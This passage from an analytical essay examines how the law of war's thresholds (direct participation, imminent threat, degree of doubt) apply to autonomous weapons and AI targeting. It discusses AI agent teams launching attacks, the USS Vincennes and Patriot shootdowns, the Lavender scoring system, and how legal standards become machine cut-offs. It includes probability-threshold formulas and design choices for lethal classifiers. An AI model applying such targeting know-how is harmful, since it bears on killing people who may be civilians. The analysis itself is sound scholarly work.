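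Saito and colleagues think the ICRC's test can handle the first two, because a person still makes the operative decisions. They argue that the team of agents satisfies neither version of direct causation. Many steps separate the launch from the harm, and software takes all of them. The integral-part rule links one person's act to the acts of other people, and no one else acts here. The operation is also not "concrete" at launch, since the agents have not yet worked out what it will involve. The test therefore groups the volunteer with the weapons researchers, although he has deliberately launched an attack on a military target.

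They propose locating the problem by measuring how much the human decided at the start. At level 1, the person specifies the target, the method and every step. At level 2 the software selects the technique, and at level 3 the whole method. At level 4 the person gives only a scope, such as one military installation, within which the software picks targets. At level 5 the person states only an objective. Approving steps during the attack doesn't affect the level. They think the ICRC's test works well at levels 1 and 2, becomes debatable at 3 and 4, and fails at 5. They put the walk-away scenario at level 5, which is questionable, because a volunteer who names the organisation to attack seems at least as close to level 4.

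Mines and booby traps are the obvious counterexample, since the ICRC treats the harm they do as direct, however long it takes. Saito and colleagues reply that a mine merely carries out a decision made by the person who laid it, whereas the agents make new decisions. That difference is real but may not help their argument much. Someone who lays a pressure mine fixes the place and the trigger without knowing who will step on it, while the volunteer knows whom he is attacking but leaves the method open. It would be odd if the mine-layer's choice, which is less discriminating, were the more direct one. The bomb loaders are also a problem for the argument, because the ICRC accepts that their operation is specific before anyone has chosen the target. However, a human crew will choose the target later, so this example answers the objection about concreteness but not the one about the absence of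 people.

Launching the agents is probably better described as the attack itself. Financing or making weapons is remote from the harm partly because someone else still has to use them, whereas nobody has to do anything else after this launch. If so, the paper has found another case that "one causal step" describes badly, but it hasn't shown that the volunteer's participation must count as indirect under the ICRC's test.

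The paper's point about time is harder to answer. The ICRC counts only the immediate execution of a remote attack, and the preparation that forms part of that execution, as direct participation. If execution means the launch, the volunteer can be targeted for only a few minutes, although the attack lasts for days. If it means the whole attack, he remains a target even while he is asleep and has nothing left to do.

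### What sensors can observe

A drone's sensors can measure the distance from the yard to the road, recognise wire and artillery shells on a bench, and follow a truck towards the front. They can therefore partly check the Department of Defense's proximity condition. The ICRC's reading depends on whether the electrician's bomb is for a particular operation, which sensors cannot detect and someone would have to learn from an informant or an intercepted message. An engineer who wanted a working classifier would be drawn to the American wording because it is easier to check, whether or not it is the correct reading, and would end up with the one that exposes the electrician to attack.

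Camera images also don't show purpose. The ICRC wants attackers to infer the belligerent nexus from objectively verifiable facts, but its own examples show that an image may not contain enough of them. Refugees who block a road that an army needs are not participating, while civilians who block the same road to cover an insurgent retreat may be, yet both groups look like a crowd on a road from above. It is similarly hard to distinguish a willing human shield from a hostage in an image, or a driver who knows what is in his van from one who doesn't.

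A person's role takes longer to establish. The ICRC allows an attacker to infer a continuous combat function from uniforms, certain weapons or repeated participation. To infer it from repeated participation, a machine would have to recognise the same person over several weeks and classify each earlier act correctly. The Department of Defense Manual's signs of membership include entering a group's safe houses, using its secret routes and travelling with its members in remote places. Surveillance can detect all of these, but a doctor kidnapped by the group would show the same signs. The Manual supports them largely with American court rulings about prisoners, in which judges could examine captured documents and hear the prisoner's explanation.

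## Imminent threat and hostile intent

Even if the electrician is still protected as a civilian, soldiers may shoot him in self-defence to stop him killing someone. This permission does not depend on his status or on whether an armed conflict exists. It usually requires the threat to be imminent, but at least three sets of rules use "imminent" for different decisions.

Governments cite an imminent threat to explain why they attacked another country first. Commanders of ships and patrols apply the concept under rules of engagement, the orders that tell forces when they may fire. For police, the concept appears in Principle 9 of the UN Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms, adopted in 1990. Officers may fire at someone in defence against an "imminent threat of death or serious injury", or in a few other situations such as stopping a dangerous person's escape, and only when milder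 means won't work. They may shoot to kill only when that is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life".

A cabinet can spend months assessing a threat to the country and can consult spies and diplomats, while a police officer may have only seconds. A definition of "imminent threat" that suits one could be dangerous for the other, though lawyers sometimes borrow definitions from one context for use in the other.

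### From "about to happen" to "last chance to act"

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves a state's right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers conclude that the state must wait for the attack. Britain, the United States and many others think it may also act against an imminent one. A third position would permit force against threats further in the future. Marko Milanovic, a legal scholar quoted by Middle East Eye, says most international lawyers consider this position untenable.

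The traditional test for an imminent threat comes from a dispute over a steamboat. In December 1837, a British-led militia crossed from Canada into the United States and seized the *Caroline*, which American sympathisers had commandeered to help rebels against British rule. The militia set the boat on fire and sent it over Niagara Falls, killing two people, according to Wright, then the British government's chief legal adviser, in his 2017 *Attorney General's speech at the International Institute for Strategic Studies*. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, replied that Britain had to show that the need for self-defence was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means", and left no time to deliberate.

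Wright applied those adjectives to the threatened attack, but Webster had applied them to the need for defence. In the Lieber Institute's *Through the Looking Glass, Again* (2026), Thomas Oakley, a retired US military lawyer, builds on Webster's wording to argue that necessity is the real test and imminence is only one factor in it. Much of the modern dispute depends on this distinction, because the last chance to stop an attack may come months before the attack.

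Schmitt adopted a last-chance test in 2003, in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. He argued that a state may strike first during "the last possible window of opportunity" if the other side can attack, intends to, and has irrevocably committed itself to doing so.

The Department of Justice's *Lawfulness of a Lethal Operation Directed Against a U.S. Citizen* (2011) went further. This white paper considered when the government could kill an American abroad who was a senior al-Qaeda leader. A high-level official had to find that he posed an imminent threat, but did not need "clear evidence that a specific attack" would take place soon. The paper reasoned that al-Qaeda was always plotting, that the government might not know of every plot, and that the leader might disappear before the next one was ready. An official could therefore treat a leader who was continually planning attacks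 as an imminent threat. Recent involvement in such activities, with no evidence that he had given them up, would support the same conclusion.

The white paper also drew on a policing case, *Tennessee v Garner*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision that lets police shoot a fleeing suspect if they have probable cause to believe that he threatens serious physical harm. It conceded that what is reasonable for police differs substantially from what is reasonable against an enemy leader.

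In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, published a set of principles on self-defence against armed groups and other non-state actors. Principle 8 lists factors for judging imminence:

- the nature and immediacy of the threat
- the probability of an attack
- whether it would be part of a continuing pattern of armed activity
- its likely scale and the harm it would do
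- whether there will be other chances to act that would cause less collateral harm

The list is open-ended and its factors are unweighted. Under Principle 8, a state does not need to know where an attack will happen or what form it will take, as long as it has a reasonable and objective basis for thinking that one is imminent. The United States endorsed this approach in 2016 and Britain in 2017. openDemocracy reported that Australia adopted the same definition a few months after Britain.

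Dixon Osburn of Human Rights First, an American advocacy group, objected that the white paper seemed to require "neither imminence nor a specific threat". That fairly describes how it treats continual planners, whom it considers imminent threats even on days when they do nothing. The British version is more cautious, and Wright denied that it allowed force to stop a threat from materialising. But Just Security's *The United Kingdom's "Modern Law of Self-Defence"* said he had not made clear whether the attack had to be imminent, the defence had to be immediately necessary, or some combination of the two. Akande and Liefländer (2017), in *Clarifying Necessity, Imminence, and Proportionality in the Law of Self-Defense*, also found the content of Bethlehem's requirements "somewhat unclear".

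A further difficulty is that the last chance to act depends partly on the defender's capabilities. A state whose bombs cannot reach a deep bunker loses its chance earlier than one whose bombs can, even if the enemy behaves the same way towards both.

### The strikes on Iran

On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, missile forces and senior commanders. In *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Israel*, Danon (2025) forwarded the government's justification to the UN Security Council. The government called Iran's nuclear and missile programmes an "existential and imminent threat", and the operation the "last window of opportunity" to keep Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons. The last chance to keep Iran from acquiring a weapon comes before the last chance to stop Iran from using one.

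Schmitt applied his own test to Israel's attack on Iran in the Lieber Institute's *Israel's Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (2025). The evidence for Israel's case was that Iranian leaders had repeatedly called for its destruction, the International Atomic Energy Agency had just found Iran in breach of its obligations, and Iran could have assembled a weapon quickly and hidden it underground. The evidence against it was that American intelligence had assessed in March that Iran was not building a bomb, and that Iran and the United States had scheduled more talks for 15 June. Schmitt concluded that the attack failed the traditional test, and that lawyers could argue either way under his, though Israel's case needed "a somewhat liberal interpretation" of each requirement. Milanovic thought the attack "almost certainly illegal".

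The United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites later that month and told the United Nations that it meant to stop Iran from obtaining and using a nuclear weapon. In its reply to the United Nations (2025), Iran dismissed this justification as "speculative assertions" about its intentions.

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. The American ambassador wrote in the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026) that any analysis of imminence must take account of decades of Iranian conduct. Six weeks later, in the US State Department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), the department's legal adviser said that the government did not rely on imminence. He argued that the strikes continued an armed conflict under way since at least June 2025 and so required no new imminent threat. In a footnote, he nevertheless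 argued that the last effective opportunity to stop a nuclear attack would come before Iran had the weapon.

Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, objected in Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum* that whether an armed conflict exists is a separate question from whether a state may resort to force, and that President Trump had declared the June war officially over. The statement identified no Iranian attack after June 2025, and the Omani mediators had expected talks to continue the week after the bombing began. Finucane also noted that in 1981 the United States joined the Security Council in condemning Israel's attack on an Iraqi reactor, and said then that the capacity to destroy another state was not in itself a sufficient basis for force.

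In a letter listed on Just Security's *Operation Epic Fury* page, more than 100 international lawyers said that the 2026 strikes violated the Charter. Four former US Senior Law of War Advisors published a response. Finucane and the signatories have the better argument on this point, because if an old conflict could justify a new campaign after eight months of ceasefire, imminence would restrain only the first strike between two enemies. Israel's case in 2025 is closer, but it works only if "capability" includes a weapon that Iran didn't yet have.

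### Hostile act and hostile intent

American commanders in the field follow the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Standing Rules of Engagement* (2005), parts of which are classified. Under the public part, a unit commander has the right and the obligation to defend the unit against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces or others they have orders to protect, including force used to obstruct their mission. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent use of force against any of them.

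Imminent threat and hostile intent matter mainly for people who are not already targets. Once a senior authority has declared an enemy force hostile, American troops may attack its members without waiting for either. For everyone else, troops judge imminence from all the circumstances known at the time, and under their rules of engagement imminent "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous".

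That sentence has a sensible purpose, since a soldier who sees a man setting up a mortar shouldn't have to wait until he fires it. But the sentence sets no outer limit, and soldiers have stretched it. Gaston (2017) recounts that soldiers in Afghanistan killed civilians who came too close to convoys, ran away from international forces or tended irrigation ditches, because they assumed this behaviour signalled an imminent threat. PHAP, an association of humanitarian professionals, reports the view that clarifying the rule could help armies protect civilians better without putting their own troops at greater risk.

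Britain gave its soldiers in Iraq a card with a stricter rule. They could open fire on a person only if he was committing or about to commit an act likely to endanger life and there was no other way to prevent the danger. On a last-chance reading, by contrast, a danger that is not close can still justify force if there is no other way to prevent it. If a British patrol found the electrician at his bench, with nobody nearby and no bomb ready to explode, the card's rule would not permit them to shoot him. An American patrol might argue that he showed hostile intent, even though he was only making the weapon for others to use.

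### What a designer would have to specify

A commander can weigh all the circumstances without saying how. Someone building an autonomous defence system has to break the word into parts and settle each one:

| Part | What the designer must choose | How readings differ |
|---|---|---|
| Time to harm | How close the harm must be | "Instant" in the *Caroline* formula; no fixed limit in the American rules |
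| Capability | Whether the threat must already have the means | Yes in Schmitt's 2003 test; a weapon still in development may be enough for the State Department |
| Intent | What evidence counts | Present conduct on the British card; a history of plotting in the white paper |
| Certainty | How probable the attack must be | "Almost certainly" coming for Schmitt; one factor among several for Bethlehem |
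| Last opportunity | Which alternatives the defender must have lost | An extra condition on the British card; a substitute for closeness in time in the white paper |

The designer also has to decide how the parts combine. A system could require all of them, or let a high score on one make up for a low score on another. Bethlehem's list supports the second approach, since a government may presumably accept a lower probability when the likely harm is enormous. A captain defending a ship against a small drone has less reason to do so.

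### A drone approaching a ship

Suppose a warship is anchored off a coast, and its radar detects an unidentified drone flying straight towards it at 50 metres per second. An armed group has been attacking ships with explosive drones all week, and this drone's operator hasn't answered two radio warnings. The captain reasonably concludes that the drone can do serious damage and will probably attack.

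The drone is 10 kilometres from the ship, 200 seconds away, and about to disappear behind a headland. It will reappear at 1.5 kilometres, 30 seconds away. The ship's only defence is its missiles, which need 40 seconds to launch and reach a target.

Under one definition, a threat is imminent when harm is less than 60 seconds away, so a ship must hold fire on a drone 10 kilometres away. The drone reaches the 60-second threshold at 3 kilometres, when a headland hides it from the ship. Under another definition, a threat is imminent when waiting would lose the last effective shot, so the ship may fire at 10 kilometres. The decision at 10 kilometres depends on which definition applies, even when everyone agrees on what the drone is doing.

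If the ship also had a gun that could stop the drone anywhere between 2 kilometres and 500 metres, it would have 20 seconds to fire the gun after the drone reappeared. The last-opportunity definition would then require the ship to wait, although nothing about the drone had changed. This definition can be stricter than the 60-second definition. In open water, with a drone 50 seconds away, the 60-second definition would already permit the ship to fire a missile, while the last-opportunity definition would still require it to wait and use the gun.

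Both answers rely on the captain's judgement that the drone will probably attack. If a designer encoded only the timing, the ship would shoot down any drone about to fly behind a headland, even one operated by a surveyor.

### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later the cruiser shot down the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

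The ship's combat system, Aegis, had tracked the airliner accurately. Its recordings showed the aircraft climbing steadily in a commercial air corridor and transmitting a civilian identification code. But the crew identified it as an F-14 fighter after a sailor picked up a military code that probably came from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. Others told the captain, Will Rogers, that it was descending towards the ship. After repeated warnings went unanswered, Rogers gave permission to fire when the aircraft was roughly ten nautical miles away. A year earlier, Iraqi missiles had killed 37 sailors on the USS *Stark*, which never fired back, and American captains in the Gulf knew that they did not have to wait to be hit before firing.

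The navy's investigation, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had worked as designed and that stress and "unconscious distortion of data" might have played a major part. It recommended showing altitude on the system's large screens. It also found that Rogers had acted reasonably on the information he had, and that Iran was partly responsible because it let an airliner fly over a battle. The UN's civil aviation agency noted that the American warships could not monitor ordinary air traffic control frequencies.

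The uncertainty was mostly factual. Many definitions of hostile intent would cover a fighter descending on a ship and ignoring warnings, but none of them would cover an airliner climbing along its usual route. The broad American definition mattered mainly because it let Rogers act before anyone had resolved the contradiction between the crew's reports and the ship's data.

### The Patriot batteries

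During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft. On 23 March a battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the battery had received no reply to its request for a friendly identification signal. The battery's operators had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence.

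The British board of inquiry found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement for anti-radiation missiles. It criticised the classification criteria as too broad, because they covered such missiles worldwide when they should have reflected the threat from Iraq. The crew's training had focused on reacting quickly to generic threats and had given them little practice in spotting false alarms. The board also thought that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed.

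On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. An officer reportedly ordered the launchers readied as a precaution, but the battery was in automatic mode and fired as soon as they were ready.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. That approach suits a heavy missile attack, but this campaign had roughly 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy ballistic missile, so even a very low rate of misclassification could kill allied pilots. The board recommended giving operators more control.

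## Doubt and the degree of certainty required

Even if everyone agreed that soldiers may attack a civilian who assembles roadside bombs, a drone's operators would still have to decide how sure they must be that a man in a yard is building a bomb and not mending a water pump.

Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I requires attackers who are unsure whether someone is a civilian to treat that person as one. Article 52(3) sets a similar rule for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. If attackers doubt whether the enemy is using such an object for military action, they must presume that the object is not being used that way. The Protocol covers only international conflicts, but the ICRC thinks a similar approach is justified in conflicts with armed groups.

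Read literally, Article 50(1) doesn't help the man in the yard, because he is certainly a civilian and the doubt is about what he is doing. *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) treats doubt about a person's conduct and doubt about his status as one problem. That seems sensible, since a mistake about either can kill someone the law protects.

### How much doubt is too much

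The rule can't mean that any doubt at all forbids an attack, because some doubt nearly always remains and armies have never fought that way. When diplomats negotiated the Protocol in the 1970s, Belgium and Britain proposed that the presumption last until there were reasonable grounds to think a person was about to commit a hostile act. Australia proposed that it last until his status was otherwise clear. According to Schmitt and Schauss, the conference rejected such amendments and left the necessary degree of doubt unsettled. A later commentary by three participants rules out attacks based on "mere speculation". Nobody seems to oppose that minimum, but an attacker can have much better evidence than speculation and still be far from sure.

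States that joined the Protocol have filled the gap in different ways. Britain gives a person the benefit of the doubt only in cases of "substantial doubt", and says that the rule doesn't override a commander's duty to protect his troops. Nasu and Watts, two law professors at the US Military Academy, note in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) that Norway's manual weighs the degree of doubt against the consequences of not attacking. The ICRC's Guidance calls for the certainty "that can reasonably be achieved in the circumstances", taking account of the intelligence available, the urgency and the harm a mistake would do. Under that wording, an army with better cameras has to be more certain, and a person whose status is in doubt is probably less safe in bad weather, when less certainty can be achieved.

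Some scholars have tried to be more exact. Geoffrey Corn borrowed the levels of proof that American courts apply to police searches. He would require only reasonable suspicion for enemy soldiers and equipment, and probable cause for objects in normal civilian use. For a civilian who seems to be taking a direct part in hostilities, he would require that the person more likely than not is doing so. Adil Haque sets a higher minimum. He wants the evidence that someone is a lawful target to clearly outweigh the evidence that he isn't, and the certainty he requires rises steeply as the target's military importance falls, because he thinks it is worse to kill an innocent person than to spare a dangerous one who may go on to kill. A 55% chance that a civilian is building a bomb would satisfy Corn's standard but presumably not Haque's.

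### The American reversal

The Department of Defense's Law of War Manual originally rejected the doubt rule. The 2015 edition denied that customary law contains any presumption of civilian status and prohibited only attacks based on "merely hypothetical or speculative considerations". It argued that such a presumption would demand more certainty than war allows and encourage fighters to hide among civilians.

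On 31 July 2023 the department reversed its position. Under the revised Manual, commanders "must presume" that people and objects are protected "unless the information available at the time indicates" that they are military objectives. A footnote adds that this doesn't make courtroom rules of evidence apply in combat.

Nasu and Watts object that the revision goes further than the Protocol. The Protocol's rule applies only in cases of doubt, whereas the Manual seems to make civilian status the starting point for every decision. They also think the Protocol's drafters deliberately wrote "considered" rather than "presumed" when referring to people, to avoid suggesting a formal legal presumption. The three participants write in their commentary that the two words mean the same thing here. The difference may be small in practice, since a gunner facing a column of enemy tanks will immediately overcome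 any presumption of civilian status.

The word "indicates" causes more trouble. A lawyer who had advised on targeting wrote in *Practical Concerns Related to the Presumption of Civilian Status* (Articles of War) that it would be unthinkable to tell a commander to presume a target is a civilian without being able to say how much certainty overcomes the presumption. Every military practitioner the lawyer had spoken to disliked the change.

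American forces have also followed standards of certainty set by policy. In Afghanistan and Iraq, troops needed "reasonable certainty" that a proposed target was a legitimate military target. In 2013 the White House required "near certainty" for counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields, both about the target and about whether non-combatants would be unharmed. Schmitt and Schauss warn that such policies may be stricter than the law. Neither phrase has a numerical definition, so a programmer encoding "reasonable certainty" could defend a threshold of 0.7 or 0.95.

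### Deriving a cut-off

An autonomous system needs a cut-off, the probability above which it treats a category as satisfied. One way to choose it is to compare the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that a person is a lawful target, *C* the cost of a wrongful attack and *M* the cost of a missed one. An attack is wrongful with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*. Holding fire is a mistake with probability *p*, so its expected cost is *pM*. Attacking has the lower expected cost when

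(1 − *p*)*C* < *pM*, which rearranges to *p* > *C*/(*C* + *M*).

If a wrongful attack is nine times as bad as a missed one, the cut-off is 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9. The formula also works backwards, so that any cut-off implies a ratio:

| Cut-off | Cost of a wrongful attack, as a multiple of a missed one |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 9 |
| 0.95 | 19 |
| 0.99 | 99 |

Raising the required certainty from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the weight given to a wrongful attack, relative to a missed one, by eleven.

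Schmitt and Schauss propose a fuller version that weighs the value of an attack's desired effect against the harm of hitting the wrong person, each discounted by its probability. If the weapon is equally likely to kill whoever is there, that probability cancels out and leaves the formula above, except that *M* shrinks when killing the target might achieve little. If the group might quickly replace a dead leader, for example, so that there is only an even chance of disrupting it, *M* halves. A ratio of nine then becomes eighteen, and the cut-off rises from 0.9 to about 0.95. *M* also shrinks if the drone can circle for an hour and look again, because it then covers only what would be lost by an hour's delay, and the system should need to be much surer before it fires at once.

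When a target is very valuable, the formula can permit an attack on someone who is probably a civilian. If missing an enemy commander were four times as bad as killing a civilian by mistake, the cut-off would be 0.2. That is hard to reconcile with the rule that attackers must treat people as civilians when their status is in doubt. Schmitt and Schauss accept that a valuable target may justify a significant risk of misidentification, while Haque's minimum would block the attack. A designer who used the formula should probably add a floor above 0.5.

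The law specifies neither *C* nor *M*. Schmitt and Schauss decline to name a threshold and warn against applying their formulae mechanically. Anyone who sets a targeting system's threshold at 0.9 is therefore deciding a question that the Protocol's drafters left open. The Protocol's text supports 0.8 or 0.99 just as well.

### Whether to use numbers at all

Any deployed system that acts on a score has a cut-off, even if nobody has discussed it, and that is a good reason to choose the cut-off openly. Under a phrase such as "substantial doubt", two officers with the same evidence can reach opposite decisions, and neither has to say how many mistaken deaths he would accept. With a numerical cut-off, the system treats like cases alike, and whoever sets the number has to acknowledge what ratio of mistaken deaths they accept. Inspectors can also check the results afterwards. If the system attacked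 1,000 people, each with at least a 0.9 probability of being a lawful target, roughly 900 or more should turn out to have been lawful targets.

All this depends on the probabilities being right. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 90% of the people it scores at 90 really are fighters, for example, but a classifier can rank people sensibly without being well calibrated. The threshold can also be falsely precise, because nobody can measure the military value of a death closely enough to defend 0.87 over 0.85.

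Accuracy figures can mislead even when they are correct. Suppose a town has 100,000 adults, of whom 1,000 are fighters, and a classifier is right about 95% of the fighters and 95% of the civilians:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Civilians | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,900 | 94,100 | 100,000 |

Only 950 of the 5,900 people the classifier flags, about 16%, are fighters. Civilians outnumber fighters by 99 to 1, so the 5% of civilians it wrongly flags far outnumber the 95% of fighters it correctly flags. By the formula, attacking everyone on the list would make sense only if missing a fighter were more than five times as bad as killing a civilian. For 90% of the flagged people to be fighters, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one civilian in 940, instead of one in 20. At a firing position where half the people were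 fighters, 95% of the people the same classifier flagged would be fighters, so a good test result from the front is weak evidence of how it will perform in a town.

A second check helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first's. Suppose another classifier, equally accurate, examined the 5,900 people and made its mistakes for unrelated reasons. About 900 fighters and 250 civilians would remain, so nearly 80% of the people on the list would be fighters. But if both classifiers rely on phone data, and a fighter has given his phone to his brother, both will flag the brother. Every copy of a program also makes the same mistakes, which is less likely with different soldiers.

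### Lavender

The best-known reports of an adjustable cut-off in targeting concern Lavender, a targeting aid rather than an autonomous weapon, which the Israeli army used in Gaza after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. Yuval Abraham's *‘Lavender’* (2024), published in +972 Magazine, drew on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that the system learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant.

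About two weeks into the war, according to these sources, intelligence staff checked several hundred people whom Lavender had selected and found that it had correctly identified about 90% of them. The army then approved its general use. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each suspected junior member, to confirm that the target was a man. The same officer said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". At its peak, the system marked 37,000 people.

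The 90% figure avoids the base-rate problem because the staff sampled people whom Lavender had already flagged. It still implies about 3,700 wrong names in a list of 37,000, and the true number could well have been higher. The staff checked for affiliation with Hamas, which isn't the same as a fighting role, and a source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said its training data included civil defence workers. The sample also couldn't establish how accurate the list was for people whom a lower cut-off added later. For example, if 95% of 30,000 high-scoring people were militants, and a lower cut-off then added 10,000 people of whom 75% were militants, the whole list would still be 90% right, even though a quarter of the new names were wrong.

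Under the formula, an army may lower its cut-off if missing an attack becomes more harmful or a wrongful attack becomes less harmful. Running out of targets changes neither, and if the important targets are already gone, the cut-off should be higher because missing one of the rest does less harm. Social media platforms have also changed their cut-offs in wartime, but they can restore a post. The officer who described the lower cut-off also defended the system, saying that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He is right that grief can affect a soldier's judgment, but a cut-off that changes with the demand for targets loses much of the consistency he valued.

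The army rejected this account. It told +972 Magazine that its tools only assist analysts, who must independently verify that each target is lawful. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) quotes another statement, in which the army called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the army denied using any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist".

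That last denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by the head of the data science centre in Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit. In footage that +972 Magazine obtained, the colonel described a system that detected "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold". The colonel added that people make the final decisions. The lecture supports the reports of scoring and a cut-off, but not the reports of hasty review.

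Later work has mostly added analysis. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four of the army's digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, an interview about their research paper on Lavender, Woodcock and Rehak (2026) explain that Lavender learned from a few confirmed militants and a large population whose status was unknown. If so, its score measured how closely a person resembled known militants. Converting that score into a probability that the person is a militant requires an estimate of how many militants there are, which can't be derived from such data without further assumptions.

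In September 2026 Abraham and Rachel Szor released *NAZA*, a documentary with further testimony from Israeli personnel. Its title is the army's shorthand for collateral damage. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* objected that estimating civilian deaths before a strike isn't evidence of targeting civilians, and that the film relies heavily on anonymous sources. The existence of a scoring system with an adjustable cut-off is now fairly well established, but the 10% error rate and the 20-second reviews still depend on unnamed witnesses.

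Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that once an army produces targets by the thousand, examining attacks one at a time shows almost nothing about the overall result. The 10% error rate that witnesses reported illustrates this, if it is accurate. As *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* explains, the law judges soldiers on the information reasonably available to them when they decided. An officer deciding on one name, with a 90% chance of being right, might therefore have a defence. Whoever approved using the whole list had different information, because a 10% error rate across 37,000 names meant thousands of mistakes.

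## How a legal threshold becomes a machine setting

A cut-off of 0.9 means little until someone defines what must be 90% likely. For Lavender, the definition of a Hamas operative reportedly kept changing. An Israeli intelligence source quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre said that the number of targets depended on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". When the army broadened the definition, according to this source, the machine began to select police officers and civil defence staff, who "don't really endanger soldiers". The army denies using AI to identify terrorists. The ICRC regards a police officer with no fighting role as a civilian. Raising the cut-off would not reliably have removed such people from the list, because a person can score highly under a definition that is too broad.

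Encoding means fixing a legal threshold in a system before use, and people can do it at six points. The table applies them to the electrician who assembles roadside bombs:

| Stage | What someone fixes | Who usually decides | What an investigator could find later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written definition | Whether "participant" includes people who build bombs for others | Lawyers and officials | A document, if the state releases it |
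| Observable features | Whether the system uses distance from the road, phone contacts or intercepted orders | Engineers, sometimes with lawyers | The features in the system, but rarely the rejected ones |
| Training labels | Which examples of bomb-making count as participation | Annotators, and whoever wrote their instructions | The labels, but seldom the disagreements |
| Cut-off | How high the score must be | Engineers or commanders | A number, if the system logs changes |
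| Mission configuration | Where, when and against whom the system may act | A commander with a legal adviser | The order and the settings |
| Instruction to a language model | Which words guide the model | Whoever writes the instruction, and in effect the model's developer | The words, but not how the model interpreted them |

### Writing the law as code

A hand-written program has no training labels, so programmers have to turn the law into rules themselves. They have to make choices even with a speed limit. If a car records its speed every second, they must decide whether ten minutes above the limit is one offence or 600. Robohub, a robotics news site, describes an experiment in which 52 programmers had to automate speed limit enforcement. The number and type of tickets varied significantly with the programmers' assumptions, according to Practical Ethics, an Oxford blog.

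In 2009, Ronald Arkin and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology used US Army funding to build a prototype of the ethical governor, an early attempt to code the law of war directly. The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out. It lets an attack proceed only if no prohibition applies and the rules of engagement call for it. It then searches for a weapon and aiming point that limit harm to civilians. In one simulation, a drone found enemy troops at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because the designers had classed the cemetery as a cultural landmark.

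The designers stored an English description beside each logical formula, so a reader can compare the two. Here the description bans attacks on cultural property, but the formula is much broader and blocks attacks on any identified target near a cultural landmark. The electrician's threshold would be harder to find because the governor receives the label "combatant" or "noncombatant" from separate perception software. Arkin's team assumed these labels would be accurate, but whether a label is accurate can depend on how the threshold is interpreted.

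### Features and labels

A classifier can learn only from the facts it is given. Fortune (2024) reported that Lavender's training data included photos, phone data, communication patterns and social media connections. Such data reveal more about whom a man knows than about what he does, so they suit a test of membership better than a test of conduct. In the electrician's case, engineers might include his distance from the road, which sensors can measure, but leave out whether his bomb is for a particular operation, which sensors can't detect. If so, more training wouldn't let the classifier apply the ICRC's reading, and nothing in the finished system would show that the fact had been left out.

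Labels can settle the question without anyone writing a definition. Suppose three of five annotators mark footage of bomb assembly as participation and the other two don't. If the team stores only the majority answer, the classifier learns it as if it were an undisputed fact. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, note that many large datasets have only a handful of labels per item, which leaves little evidence of how far annotators disagreed.

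The cut-off depends on how bad a wrongful attack is compared with a missed one. It is the easiest choice to record, but a reader who sees 0.9 in a log can't tell which definition the score is based on.

### Orders and instructions

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to make mission configuration traceable. A planner would write the mission plan in the usual format for military orders and pair its paragraphs with rules that a machine can execute. Each rule states a condition, the act it permits or forbids, and any notice it requires. The system would record the officer who approved the plan as the person who set its scope, along with the restrictions of each state in a coalition. In the paper's fictional example, a search-and-rescue drone checks every manoeuvre against such rules, even after it loses contact with its base. *Law at the Speed of AI*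 leaves lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper.

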